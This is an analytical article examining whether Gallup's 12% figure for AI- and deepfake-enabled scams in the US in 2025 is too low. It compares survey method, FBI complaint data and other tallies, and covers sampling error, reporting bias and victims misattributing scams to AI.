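# Why the Gallup–Stop Scams Alliance figure for AI and deepfake scams is probably too low

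## How AI is used in scams and how a scam comes to be counted

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports that 12 percent of the scams from 2025 that Americans described to the polling company included artificial intelligence (AI) or a deepfake. Gallup warned that victims may find the use of AI hard to detect.

Gallup published the figure in June 2026 with the Stop Scams Alliance, which brings together technology, telecommunications and finance companies to fight scams. The figure comes from a survey of US adults, who answered for themselves or for someone else in their household. Gallup did not independently verify their accounts, so the 12% measures how often people believed that AI was involved. The true share is higher if more victims overlooked AI than wrongly suspected it, and lower if the reverse is true.

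In Gallup's survey, a scam means deceiving a person into losing money. Card skimming and identity theft count only if the thief also tricked the victim personally. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to make it seem that a person said or did something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. AI involvement means any use of AI in carrying out a scam, whether or not the victim could perceive it.

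Scammers use AI in many ways that the word "deepfake" doesn't cover. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), given to a Senate committee, describes hundreds of AI-generated "doctors" and "healers" who advertise supplements on social media. If such a doctor is invented, the video doesn't impersonate a real person. An email drafted by a chatbot is even further from a deepfake. Gallup asked about "AI or a deepfake", so a scam that relied on such an email belongs in the 12% if the respondent knew that a chatbot had drafted it.

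### What a victim can perceive

A cloned voice or a faked video reaches the victim directly, so an attentive person may notice it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints the public sends to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes telltale flaws in online job interviews where the applicant fakes a voice. The lips move out of step with the speech, or a cough is heard but not seen.

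Often nobody catches a flaw. In September 2025, according to AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, the surgeon David Amron came across a Facebook video of himself selling a $50 "miracle" cream for lipedema, the painful fat disorder that he treats. He had never made the video or endorsed the cream. Some of his own patients bought it, although they had met the man and heard him speak. (How well people in general tell real voices and faces from synthetic ones is a question for experiments.)

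Whether a victim later finds out that a scammer used AI depends a good deal on whom the scammer imitated. A parent who hears a son begging for bail money can ring the son, but a customer who hears a bank employee has no real voice to compare with the one on the phone. Scams that imitate organisations are much more common than those that imitate family. In 2025, the fraud helpline run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, took about 20,400 reports of scammers posing as businesses or government and only 700 of scammers posing as family. The FBI (2024) advises anyone who gets a suspicious call to hang up and dial the bank or other organisation directly. That exposes an impostor, but the victim still does not know whether the voice was human or AI-generated.

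A victim can judge a chatbot that passes for a person only by how it converses. Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive from the Boston area, told AARP about a job scam that began in May 2025 with an unsolicited email. It advertised a fake work-from-home job at a real Chicago medical device company for $300,000 a year. O'Brien applied, and the scammers interviewed him by text on WhatsApp, where he concluded that he was chatting with a chatbot because it took in what he wrote and commented on it. They then sent him a ten-page job description, which he thinks an AI tool helped to write, and interviewed him by telephone for half an hour, using a voice that he also took for a bot's. He kept listening for mistakes and heard none. He finally became suspicious because a video call and a job offer came within days. During the video call, he accidentally sent the scammers a message meant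 for his wife, saying that it looked like a scam, and they hung up.

O'Brien's account rests on his own judgement, and AARP mentions no outside confirmation. He was better prepared than most people to make that judgement, because he had gone back to school to study AI in the workplace after a layoff in 2023. His case could not have been counted in Gallup's 12% anyway, because he lost no money.

Gallup interviewed a woman in her twenties about a fake freelance job. The job interview took place entirely in typed messages on Microsoft Teams, so she could judge only from the wording whether a person or a program was writing to her.

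AI use is even harder to detect from wording when scammers prepare material in advance. The FBI describes chat generators that write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, as well as fake profiles and scripts for romance scams. A scammer with poor English can use AI to translate every message, and can also use it to produce product photographs or a whole shop website. The victim sees all of this, but a finished email doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it. Teresa Hutson of Microsoft told AARP that the old signs of a scam, such as bad grammar and clunky websites, are less likely with AI.

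This matters for the 12% because so many scams use text and web pages. In Gallup's survey the most common element was a website that collected financial or personal information, found in 40% of scams. Text messages, emails and phone calls each played some part in 45%. In a large share of cases, then, the victim would have had little chance of knowing whether AI wrote the messages, though these figures don't show that it did.

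Some uses of AI leave no trace in the message. A scammer may use a program to pick out promising targets or to decide when to write again. In investment scams, the FBI notes, AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. An investigator who compared a few hundred of them might notice that they were generated, but each victim sees only one, and it reads like an ordinary conversation.

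### From a scam to a statistic

Some AI scams drop out of the count at each of four steps before a figure is published. The victim has to realise that it was a scam, tell someone about it, and believe that the scammer used AI. The body that receives the account then has to record it as an AI case.

Some victims never realise they were scammed. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes Adam Pratter, who sent money to someone he had met through dating apps and who claimed to be on a military deployment and short of food. Pratter realised it was a scam when the requests for money kept coming. A scammer who asks once and disappears gives no such signal. A patient who bought the cream on Amron's supposed advice might conclude only that it did not work. If AI makes scams more convincing, unrecognised scams could involve AI more often than recognised ones,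 and a survey that relies on people knowing they were deceived would miss them.

Many more cases go uncounted because victims do not tell the authorities. In Gallup's survey, 79% of victims told at least one organisation, most often their bank (55%), but only 13% told either the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. Sixty-five percent of all US adults said they would not know where to report a $5,000 loss. The number of federal agencies involved in countering scams may be part of the reason. There are at least 13, according to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from Congress's audit office. Ferraro noted that consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2024. When the FTC accounts for underreporting, it estimates that losses that year could be as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's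 *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

Victims can know they were scammed without suspecting that AI was involved. They can name the sum, describe the caller and hand over every message without wondering whether a person or an AI wrote them. Gallup asked whether AI played a part, but relied on respondents to judge. When respondents answered for a relative, their answers also depended on what the relative had noticed and told them.

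A scam must finally be recorded as involving AI, and the two main federal collections handle this differently. IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to AI, under the FBI's definition. If a victim suspected a cloned voice but didn't mention it, the complaint would not get the label. A complaint about a worthless "AI trading" scheme could get it even if the scammer never used an AI tool. IC3 did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

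The other collection is Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's database of consumer fraud reports, which also includes reports from other agencies and organisations such as the Better Business Bureau. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) notes that these reports are unverified and are not a survey. Investment scams caused the largest reported losses in 2024, at $5.7 billion. As Ferraro told the senators, the FTC does not separately count the ones that used deepfakes.

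### Missing cases and wrong answers

The ways a scam can go uncounted do not all affect the AI share equally. Non-reporting, when a victim knows of the scam but does not tell the body that is counting, reduces the number of recorded cases. It does not change the AI share as long as victims of AI scams are as likely to report as other victims.

Reported scams may not be representative of all scams. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal government, compared with 20% of scams of $2,000 or more. If scams that use AI tend to take more money, they will make up a larger share of complaints than of all scams. Non-reporting can therefore make the AI share in complaint files too high or too low.

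For Gallup's own figure, the low rate of reporting to federal agencies is mostly beside the point. Gallup asked a sample of the public directly, so a victim who never went near the FBI could still appear in the 12%. That only 13% of scams reach federal authorities is a good reason to distrust federal totals, and no reason at all to think that 12% is too low. (People who hid a scam from Gallup as well would be a different matter.)

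Non-recognition does lower the 12% figure. If a victim reports a scam but nobody notices that the scammer used AI, the case counts toward the total but not as an AI scam. The FBI believes that this happens a lot, and writes that many victims do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. But its argument is weak, because it relies on the gap between investment losses in complaints that mention AI and investment losses overall. That gap would be the same if the remaining scammers had not used AI.

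The opposite error is false attribution, in which someone attributes a scam to AI although the scammer used none. This raises the share. Proven examples are hard to find, as they are for non-recognition, because somebody would have to establish what the scammer really did. Ferraro recounts a case that shows how the mistake could arise. In February 2020, a Pennsylvania attorney took a call from his "son", who needed $9,000 for bail. The father nearly wired the money, and stopped only when his real son telephoned. He believed that he had heard an AI voice clone. He may well have been right, but the son's call proved only that the first caller was an impostor, and a human mimic can also fool a frightened parent.

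Publicity may encourage the error. In a 2023 letter to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, the FTC listed family emergency calls with a mimicked voice first among the usual types of AI scam. A victim who has heard such warnings already has AI in mind as an explanation. Smooth talk is an equally poor guide to whether a scammer used AI. One woman, cheated by a caller posing as a veterinary clinic, told Gallup that the scammers had "the perfect answer" to every question. O'Brien took similar smoothness as a sign that he was talking to a bot, but practised human swindlers are smooth too.

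Some invented numbers make the difference between the three errors plain. Suppose that there are 1,000 scams and that 300 of them involve AI.

| What happens | Scams in the count | Put down to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim reports and judges correctly | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| One victim in ten reports, with or without AI | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| In addition, 20 of the 30 AI victims do not notice the AI | 100 | 10 | 10% |
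| In addition, five of the other 70 victims wrongly blame AI | 100 | 15 | 15% |

If victims of AI scams had reported twice as often as other victims, and everyone had judged correctly whether AI was used, the count would have included 60 scams with AI and 70 without, an AI share of 46%. In the last row, a third of the scams attributed to AI did not use it, and the counted share is still only half the true share.

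## The survey: how Gallup arrived at 12%

Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults between 8 January and 18 February 2026. The 12% figure is based on the answers of the 472 who said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025.

All 5,173 respondents belonged to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who answer Gallup's surveys. Gallup recruits members by dialling random landline and mobile numbers and sometimes by sampling postal addresses, and nobody can volunteer. This makes the panel a better guide to the whole population than a web poll open to anyone. Members who had given an email address answered online, and the others answered by post.

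Gallup then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population in gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education. This corrects for having too few young men, for example, but it does little to correct for scam victims who ignore surveys, because demographic traits, as Gallup notes, poorly predict who falls for a scam. Those missing victims would skew the AI share only if victims of AI scams were more or less willing to answer than other victims, and nobody knows whether they are.

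Gallup first explained what counted as a scam, then asked respondents whether a scammer had deceived them or another household member in 2025 into losing money or giving access to a financial account. If a household had experienced several scams that year, the respondent was asked to describe only the most costly one. After weighting, 6% of adults said they were the victim and another 4% said it was someone else in the household, so roughly two in five of the scams in the data were reported by someone who was not the main target.

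The Stop Scams Alliance commissioned the survey, according to Gallup's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). The funders were JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, Match Group, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft, Somos, Feedzai, Checkr.org, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation and an industry body called the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group. Their interests differ. Feedzai sells software that detects scams, so a large and alarming problem is good for its business. Meta owns Facebook, where some of the victims Gallup interviewed saw the fake advertisement or listing that cost them money. Gallup states that the findings are its own.

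### What Gallup asked about AI

The AI figure comes from a list of features that a scam might have. Gallup asked, "Did the scam include any of the following?" and published the percentage who answered yes to each. Besides the 40% who had encountered a website collecting their details, 24% said the scam involved paying a fee in advance, 19% an investment opportunity, 17% a claim that they owed money, 17% a computer problem and 12% AI or a deepfake. One scam could have several of these features.

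Most items on the list concern things victims know from experience, such as whether they paid a fee in advance. But to say whether AI was involved, they have to work out how a stranger produced a voice or a message. Gallup says in an endnote that it left this judgement to respondents, and that the use of AI "may be difficult to evaluate or detect". Its methodology includes the definition of a scam that respondents saw, but does not define AI or deepfakes.

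Gallup addressed the accuracy of the 12% only in that endnote and a similar clause in the main text. It did not say the figure was too low, estimate how many cases respondents had missed, or cite investigators who had looked into the scams. "Difficult to detect" suggests that respondents missed cases, but when AI is difficult to evaluate, people can also see it where there was none.

Gallup did not promote the number much either. The press release does not mention AI, and neither does *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), the article presenting the survey on Gallup's news site.

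The Russian state broadcaster RT went further. Its *AI and deepfakes driving $68 bn US scam epidemic*, published within a day of the survey's release, said the authors had noted that the figure "may understate the real scale". Gallup had not written this, though it is a natural reading of Gallup's warning, and even RT said only "may". To say that 12% is *probably* an understatement takes evidence from outside the survey, because Gallup had only the respondents' own accounts and nothing to check them against.

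### How much of the 12% could be chance

Gallup reports a margin of error of ±5.2 percentage points for results from the 472. Pollsters usually quote the margin for a question that splits a sample evenly, where sampling error is largest. The margin is smaller for an answer that only a few people give, so the range for the AI share is probably narrower than the 7% to 17% that ±5.2 points would imply.

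In a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin for a share *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 472, the formula gives a margin of 4.5 points. Gallup's margin of 5.2 points is wider because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others', which reduces precision. A simple random sample of about 355 people would have the same margin. With *n* at 355 and *p* at 0.12, the formula gives 3.4 points, so the range is roughly 9% to 15%.

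Twelve percent of 472 is about 57 people. Gallup urges caution with results for a group of nearly the same size, the 59 people who had reported a scam to the FTC or the federal government, because it is so small. Any results for the AI cases alone, such as the victims' ages or typical losses, would have needed the same warning.

The range of 9% to 15% accounts only for sampling error, the variation in results from one sample of households to another. If Gallup had surveyed ten times as many victims, the margin would have shrunk to about one point, but every victim who mistook a cloned voice for a real one would still have answered no.

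### What could bias the answers

A bigger sample would not reduce the errors that come from who answered, which scam they described and how they understood the question. Gallup published too little for anyone to measure these errors, but the likely direction of some is fairly clear.

Some relatives answered for victims, which probably lowers the figure, since relatives know only what the victim noticed and told them. Suppose that 14% of victims and 9% of relatives had said yes to the AI question. With three answers from victims for every two from relatives, the combined share would be 12%. The effect could run the other way in some families. One man told Gallup that his mother shows her children every text that seems to come from a bank and asks whether it is a scam, and they may spot things that she would miss. Gallup could test this by publishing the AI share separately for victims and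 relatives.

The 12% figure is based only on each household's most costly scam of 2025. A family that lost $40 to a fake shop and $3,000 to a caller with a cloned voice would have described only the call. If AI scams tend to take more money, this rule makes AI look more common than it is across all scams. If scammers mostly use AI to create fake shops that take small sums, it makes AI look less common. The rule matters only for households with two or more scams in 2025. Gallup does not report how many there were, but they are probably a minority, since only 10% of adults reported more than one scam in their adult life.

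Respondents in January 2026 had to remember scams from a few weeks to a full year earlier. Small losses are easy to forget, and in 56% of the scams the victim lost $500 or less. It is unknown whether forgotten scams involve AI more or less often than remembered ones. People also tend to remember recent events better, so if scammers used more AI as 2025 went on, the answers would over-represent the months with more AI use. Some respondents may have mistakenly placed a scam from late 2024 in 2025, which would have the opposite effect.

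Many people would never mention AI if an interviewer asked them to describe what happened. Listing AI as a possible answer reminds those who had noticed something odd about a voice. It also offers an explanation to those who had noticed nothing, and who may find it less embarrassing to have fallen for a deepfake than for an ordinary lie. A direct question therefore increases both true and false reports of AI. This makes the figure higher than an open question would, but that alone doesn't make it too high.

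Because AI cases are such a small part of the sample, even a few careless answers could inflate the AI share. If one respondent in 200, about 26 people, had hurried through the questionnaire, answered yes to everything and invented a loss, they would make up nearly half of the 57 AI cases. Without them, the AI share would be 7%. If one respondent in 200 had carelessly answered no to everything instead, Gallup would have missed two or three real victims and the AI share would hardly have changed. Nothing suggests that careless answers were this common in Gallup's survey. Respondents who claimed a scam also had to give the amount lost, and Gallup excluded those who then reported losing no money. But this kind of error can only raise the AI share, and the margin of error does not account for it.

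The survey combined "AI" and "deepfake" in one item. Someone who had dealt with a chatbot might see the word "deepfake", think of faked videos and answer no, which would lower the figure. Someone cheated by an "AI trading" scheme might answer yes because of the name, which would raise it. The single percentage also doesn't show how many of the 57 had a faked voice or face in mind and how many meant a chatbot or a suspiciously polished email, so the 12% can't be read as the share of scams with deepfakes.

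Respondents who were unsure may have made Gallup's 12% figure too low. Gallup offered "Don't remember/Don't know" as an answer to several earlier questions, but for the AI question it published only the share who said yes. If respondents could say they didn't know, and Gallup kept them in the total, they lowered the percentage just as people who said no did. For example, if 20% were unsure, 12% of all respondents would be 15% of those who answered yes or no. If respondents had to choose between yes and no, many who said no may simply not have noticed anything.

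Gallup's data leaves out victims who never found out they had been scammed, which lowers the AI share if AI makes scams more convincing. It also leaves out people who recognised the AI in time. Someone who hears that a voice is synthetic and hangs up loses no money, so Gallup has no scam to record. The people left in the data were convinced for long enough to lose money. Some of them will have worked out afterwards that AI was involved, but as a group they are probably worse at noticing AI than the general public, which also makes it more likely that the 12% is too low.

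### Why 12% of $68 billion is not the cost of AI scams

Gallup estimated that US adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. The survey does not support multiplying that total by 12% to conclude that AI scams cost Americans $8 billion.

Gallup calculated the $68 billion by multiplying the share of adults who said they had personally lost money (5.8%), the number of adults in the United States (about 267 million), and the average personal loss ($4,371). It left out scams on other household members because it wanted to project from individuals to the adult population, but the 12% includes them. Adding those scams raises the average loss to $5,578, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

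Even with matching groups, AI's share of scams could differ from its share of losses. The median loss in the survey was $500, less than a tenth of the average, so a small number of very large losses account for much of the money. AI scams could make up 2% or 40% of total losses, depending on how many of those large losses they caused. Gallup published no loss figure for the AI cases, and it could hardly have produced a reliable one from only about 57 of them. A single loss of $100,000 would raise the group's average by about $1,750.

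The $68 billion is itself very uncertain. Gallup's 95% interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, mainly because the average depends so heavily on a few big losses. (The company calls the figure a minimum for another reason. It leaves out second and third scams in the same year, scams on children and teenagers, and anything that respondents forgot or kept to themselves.)

A scam can also involve AI without AI causing the loss. For example, a swindler might use a chatbot to tidy up the grammar of an email that would have fooled the victim anyway.

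RT ignored all this in its headline, which described AI and deepfakes as "driving" the entire $68 billion. The story itself correctly reported that 12% of victims said their scam involved AI. By the victims' own account, most of the scams behind the $68 billion did not involve AI.

A similar confusion appears in a television report from July 2026, Denver7's *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse*. The only total it gives for the year is the FBI's figure of nearly $21 billion, which covers all cybercrime. Losses in complaints that referred to AI came to $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The victim in Denver7's report, a 77-year-old Navy veteran named Mitchell Gordon, paid $200 to a fake government refund website and then lost $45,000 after he let the scammers into his computer. Denver7 does not report that the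 scammers used AI.

Feedzai, which helped fund the survey, also misreported some of its results, although not the one about AI. In *What's Unifying Americans in Polarizing Times?* (2026), Feedzai wrote that 98% of Americans see scams as a national security threat, but Gallup had asked about a threat "to individuals in the U.S." Feedzai also wrote that 75% of victims do not report their scam. In Gallup's data, 79% of victims told at least one organisation, and the 75% is the share of non-reporters who thought that reporting would not get their money back. Gallup's report is therefore a safer source for the survey's numbers.

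### Surveys that ask about encounters with AI scams

Some surveys from 2026 seem to show that AI scams are far more common than Gallup found. In June, Credit One Bank ran its own survey of 1,000 US adults, and more than two in five said they had encountered or "been close to" an AI scam (Credit One Bank, *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers*, 2026). The article was written on the bank's behalf.

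Credit One Bank's figure is a share of adults, while Gallup's 12% is a share of scams. Multiplying the 12% by the 10% of adults whose household lost money to a scam in 2025 converts it to a share of adults. About 1.2% of adults reported a household loss that year to a scam they believed involved AI. Credit One Bank's share is more than 30 times as large, but it includes people who ignored a suspicious call and lost nothing, and perhaps people who only know someone who received one.

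Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) illustrates how much the choice between counting encounters and counting losses matters. The research institute NORC surveyed 4,682 adults for the report in March and April 2026. About nine in ten had encountered some kind of cyberattack or digital scam, and 17% had lost money to one. These figures include scams and attacks that didn't use AI.

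| Survey | Who commissioned or ran it | What respondents reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Stop Scams Alliance, with corporate and other funders | A household loss in 2025 to a scam that they believed involved AI | about 1.2% |
| Consumer Reports | Consumer Reports | A loss to any cyberattack or digital scam | 17% |
| Consumer Reports | Consumer Reports | An encounter with any cyberattack or digital scam | about 90% |
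| Credit One Bank | Credit One Bank | Having encountered or been close to an AI scam | over 40% |

Smaller changes in wording also matter. Gallup found that 24% of adults had lost money to a scam at some point in their adult lives, compared with 17% in the Consumer Reports survey. In an AP-NORC poll from February 2026, which Thomson-DeVeaux describes, the share was about three in ten, but that poll also counted people who had lost only personal information. All three organisations surveyed adults nationwide within a few months of each other. The gap between the lowest and highest results is much too wide to be chance, and differences in the questions probably explain a good part of it.

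Credit One Bank also asked about losses, and nearly 10% of respondents aged 18 to 29 said they had lost money to an AI scam. That is hard to reconcile with Gallup's results, in which 6% of adults had personally lost money to a scam of *any* kind in 2025 and the rate was similar at all ages. Credit One Bank's respondents may have been thinking of a period longer than one year. The number who reported losses is also small, fewer than 20 if a fifth of the sample was under 30.

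The same age group was the most confident, with almost 35% saying they would catch an AI scam immediately. Credit One Bank could not test that confidence or check whether the scams its respondents reported involved AI. Its figure depends on people's judgement as much as Gallup's does, and that judgement may be less well founded, because someone who hung up on a strange voice after ten seconds had less to go on than someone who dealt with a scammer for weeks.

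## Complaint records: how many mention AI, and the rise through September 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them (2.2%) referred to AI. That share is less than a fifth of Gallup's 12%. People who filed the complaints referring to AI reported losing $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion that all complainants reported losing.

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first in the centre's 25 years to include a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), so there is no earlier annual figure for comparison.

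Many complaints to IC3 are not about scams but about stolen databases, ransomware or stalking. Leaving those out doesn't change the AI share, which stays at 2.2%. The FBI classes 452,868 complaints as cyber-enabled fraud, which is exactly the sum of sixteen of its crime types, and complainants referred to AI in 9,983 of them.

### What counts as a reference to AI

A complaint needs only to refer to AI to qualify for IC3's "AI Related" label. The FBI calls this label a descriptor, meaning a tag for the medium or tool that criminals used. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such details. It is unclear from the definition whether they read for signs of AI or search for certain words, and whether "deepfake" or "cloned voice" is enough without the word "AI".

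A complaint that only mentions AI is also much weaker evidence of an AI scam than one that describes how the scammer used it. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, examined complaints to the FTC, and some were about AI products themselves, citing shoddy customer service or chatbots that made antisemitic remarks. PYMNTS's *FTC Sees Jump in AI-Related Scams on Social Media* describes a count of complaints about advertisements in which the advertiser either used AI or only claimed to. If people write to IC3 in the same way, some of the 22,364 complaints are about scams that involved no AI.

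Others tend to leave out this uncertainty when they repeat the figure. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes the $893 million as "tied to AI-enabled scams". AARP likewise attributes the sum to "AI-related scams" and gives cloned voices and deepfakes as examples.

Complainants mention AI far more often in connection with some crimes than with others.

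| Crime type | Complaints in 2025 | With a reference to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
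| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

The breakdown by FBI crime type covers only 13,496 of the complaints that referred to AI. It leaves out 40% of those complaints and 24% of complaints overall. Among the complaints with no listed type, 3.7% referred to AI, so the true shares for some crimes are probably a little higher than in the table.

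Phishing and business email compromise, which both rely heavily on written messages, have the lowest shares of complaints mentioning AI. In business email compromise, criminals trick a company into sending them money, for example with an email in the chief executive's name. The FBI lists such emails first among the ways criminals could use AI, yet only one business email compromise complaint in 183 mentioned it. The complaints can't show whether scammers seldom used AI for these emails or used it routinely without the companies noticing.

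Investment fraud ranks first and is just as ambiguous. Scammers promote fake investments with AI-generated videos of celebrities, which victims may later recognise as fake. They also sell "AI trading" schemes, and complaints about these can get the AI label even if the scammer used no AI.

Complaints from people aged 60 and over referred to AI less often than those from people under 18 (1.6% compared with 2.7%). Younger people may be quicker to think of AI, or criminals may use it on them more. The gap may also arise because the two groups complain about different crimes. Extortion makes up 39% of the complaints from minors.

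### Why 2% of complaints and 12% of scams

Gallup estimated that 15.1 million adults were scammed in 2025 and found that victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement, which includes the FBI and IC3. Seven percent of 15.1 million is about 1.06 million, close to the number of complaints that IC3 received. If these were the same people, the AI shares should also be similar, but one is more than five times the other.

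The totals match partly by chance. Gallup's 7% represents only about 33 respondents, so sampling error alone allows for about 650,000 to 1.5 million reports. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a poll in which 15% of scam victims had gone to federal law enforcement, about twice Gallup's share. IC3's million complaints include some from businesses and people outside the United States, and some people filed twice. Its fraud complaints total less than half of 1.06 million.

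Still, the two groups of victims overlap, and sampling error can't explain the difference in AI shares. Even the low end of the survey's margin of error, 9%, is four times IC3's figure.

A more promising explanation is that Gallup asked every victim about AI, whereas IC3's AI label depends on complainants mentioning it. The survey implies that AI seemed to be involved in about 1.8 million scams (12% of 15.1 million). If victims reported 7% of those to federal law enforcement, IC3 should have received about 127,000 complaints from people who suspected AI. It labelled 22,364 complaints as involving AI. If nothing else differed between the two sources, fewer than one in five complainants who suspected AI mentioned it.

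That would not be very surprising, because someone who has just lost $5,000 wants it back, and is more likely to write down account numbers and dates than a theory about how the caller produced his voice. Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because IC3 labels it by almost the same rule. The FBI counted 181,565 complaints with some reference to virtual currency, 18% of the total. Victims who paid in cryptocurrency know that they did, and it is central to what happened to their money, but AI is often neither known to the victim nor central to the loss.

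A different mix of scams cannot explain much of the gap. Investment opportunities featured in 19% of Gallup's scams, while investment fraud makes up only 7% of IC3's complaints. This pulls IC3's AI share down, because investment complaints mention AI most often. But even if every complaint had been about investment fraud, the AI share would be only about 6%, half of Gallup's figure. (The complaints without a listed type could raise that somewhat.)

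The size of the losses doesn't explain the gap either. Victims report costly scams more often, so AI scams would be over-represented at IC3 if they cost more. The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that referred to AI and $20,699 in all complaints, but most of that difference is due to investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the AI losses and 41% of losses overall. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. Loss size therefore probably has little effect on the AI share, and any effect it does have makes the gap harder to explain.

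The remaining possible explanation is that some survey respondents wrongly blamed AI. For IC3's 2.2% to be correct for Gallup's victims as well, about 46 of the 57 respondents who said yes would have to be wrong. That would mean about one in ten victims of scams without AI blamed AI when asked. Such an error rate is possible, but there is no reason to treat 2.2% as correct. IC3's complainants are also guessing, and a victim who wrongly believes a scammer used a voice clone can say so in a complaint as easily as in a survey.

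Prompting is probably the main reason for the gap, since the other differences between the two sources explain little. But the complaints don't show how many of the suspicions it brought out were correct, so IC3's low share is poor evidence that 12% is either too high or too low. IC3 could test the effect of prompting by adding a yes-or-no question about AI to the form for a random half of complainants. If the share in that half rose to around 12%, prompting would explain the gap, but someone would still have to find out how many of those people were right.

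SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is very likely true of the total cost of AI scams, because most victims never complain to IC3. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a case must pass to reach a public database of AI incidents. If each filter let through half of the remaining cases, fewer than 2% would reach the database. The paper concludes that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

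Complaint records also miss scams that don't involve AI, so a lower bound on the number of AI scams doesn't give a lower bound on their share. The true number could be far above 22,364, while the true share could be above, below or equal to 2.2% or 12%.

### Where the rise through September 2025 comes from

Another argument for a higher figure is that complaints about deepfakes rose through September 2025. The most likely source for this claim is a December 2025 study by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. The lab analysed 531,000 fraud reports from AARP's helpline and from Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's service for reporting scams. According to AARP's summary, scams that victims identified as AI-enabled, for example because of a realistic voice or video, increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025.

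AARP gives no yearly counts and no end date for the data, and its members' magazine repeated the finding in nearly the same words in spring 2026. The study came out in December, so it cannot cover all of 2025. According to AARP, half of the helpline's scam reports in 2025 were about impostors, and most of those were the 20,400 about fake businesses and officials, with another 700 about fake relatives. This puts the study's 2025 total for the helpline between about 42,000 and 82,000. Nearly 100,000 people reported a scam to the helpline over the full year, according to Senior Planet's *2025's Top Scams*. If calls came in evenly and the researchers left none out, the data end between June and late October, which is consistent with September but does not confirm it.

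The study does not count deepfakes specifically, so a victim who identified a chatbot would presumably be counted too. It has the same weakness as Gallup's survey because it relies on what victims identified. It measures suspicions of AI, which can grow faster or more slowly than AI use.

The twenty-fold increase is also not enough to work out the share of reports in which victims blamed AI. If the total number of reports stayed the same and that share was 0.1% in 2023, it would be 2% in 2025, about the same as IC3's. It would have to start at 0.6% to reach 12%.

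IC3's complaints also suggest a rise, over a shorter period. IC3 counted just over 9,000 AI-related complaints from January to July 2025, or about 1,300 a month. Its full-year total was 22,364, which implies about 2,700 a month from August to December. If IC3 used the same counting rule throughout, the monthly average roughly doubled. These averages can't show whether the increase came before or after the end of September.

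The FTC's data add very little. In February 2023 the FTC received two complaints about advertisements that mentioned AI, and a year later it received 14, according to PYMNTS, which cites a March 2024 Bloomberg report based on a document obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. These numbers are too small to support a growth rate, stop long before September 2025, and include complaints about advertisers who only promoted their use of AI. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson acknowledged that they may not indicate a widespread problem.

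### Incident tallies and other units

The *Q3 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection software, covers July through September 2025 but counts incidents rather than complaints. It lists 980 incidents involving businesses, including faked executives on Zoom calls, North Korean operatives who use deepfakes to get remote jobs, and fake videos of product defects meant to damage a competitor. None of these would normally appear in a survey of households that lost money.

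An incident can also have more than one victim. In one case that Resemble AI describes, 13 people in Singapore together lost more than 360,000 Singapore dollars. A tally of incidents might count that once, while a complaint centre could receive 13 complaints. News coverage can distort these tallies too. The OECD's database of AI incidents groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of one another, so one event can become several entries, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out. The OECD's database held 9,218 incidents at the time of writing. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors, held 1,460, although the two probably draw on many of the same sources.

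This makes growth rates for incidents hard to interpret. PIA Western Alliance, an association of insurance agents, repeats a figure from the comparison site BrokerChooser that deepfake fraud incidents rose by 982.14% in 2025. No such tally can be precise to two decimal places. The same article lists AI-related complaints to the FBI by crime type, but pairs the fifth-largest number of complaints with the fifth-largest loss, and so on down the list. It therefore gives harassment and stalking a loss of $18.8 million, which is the FBI's figure for personal data breaches.

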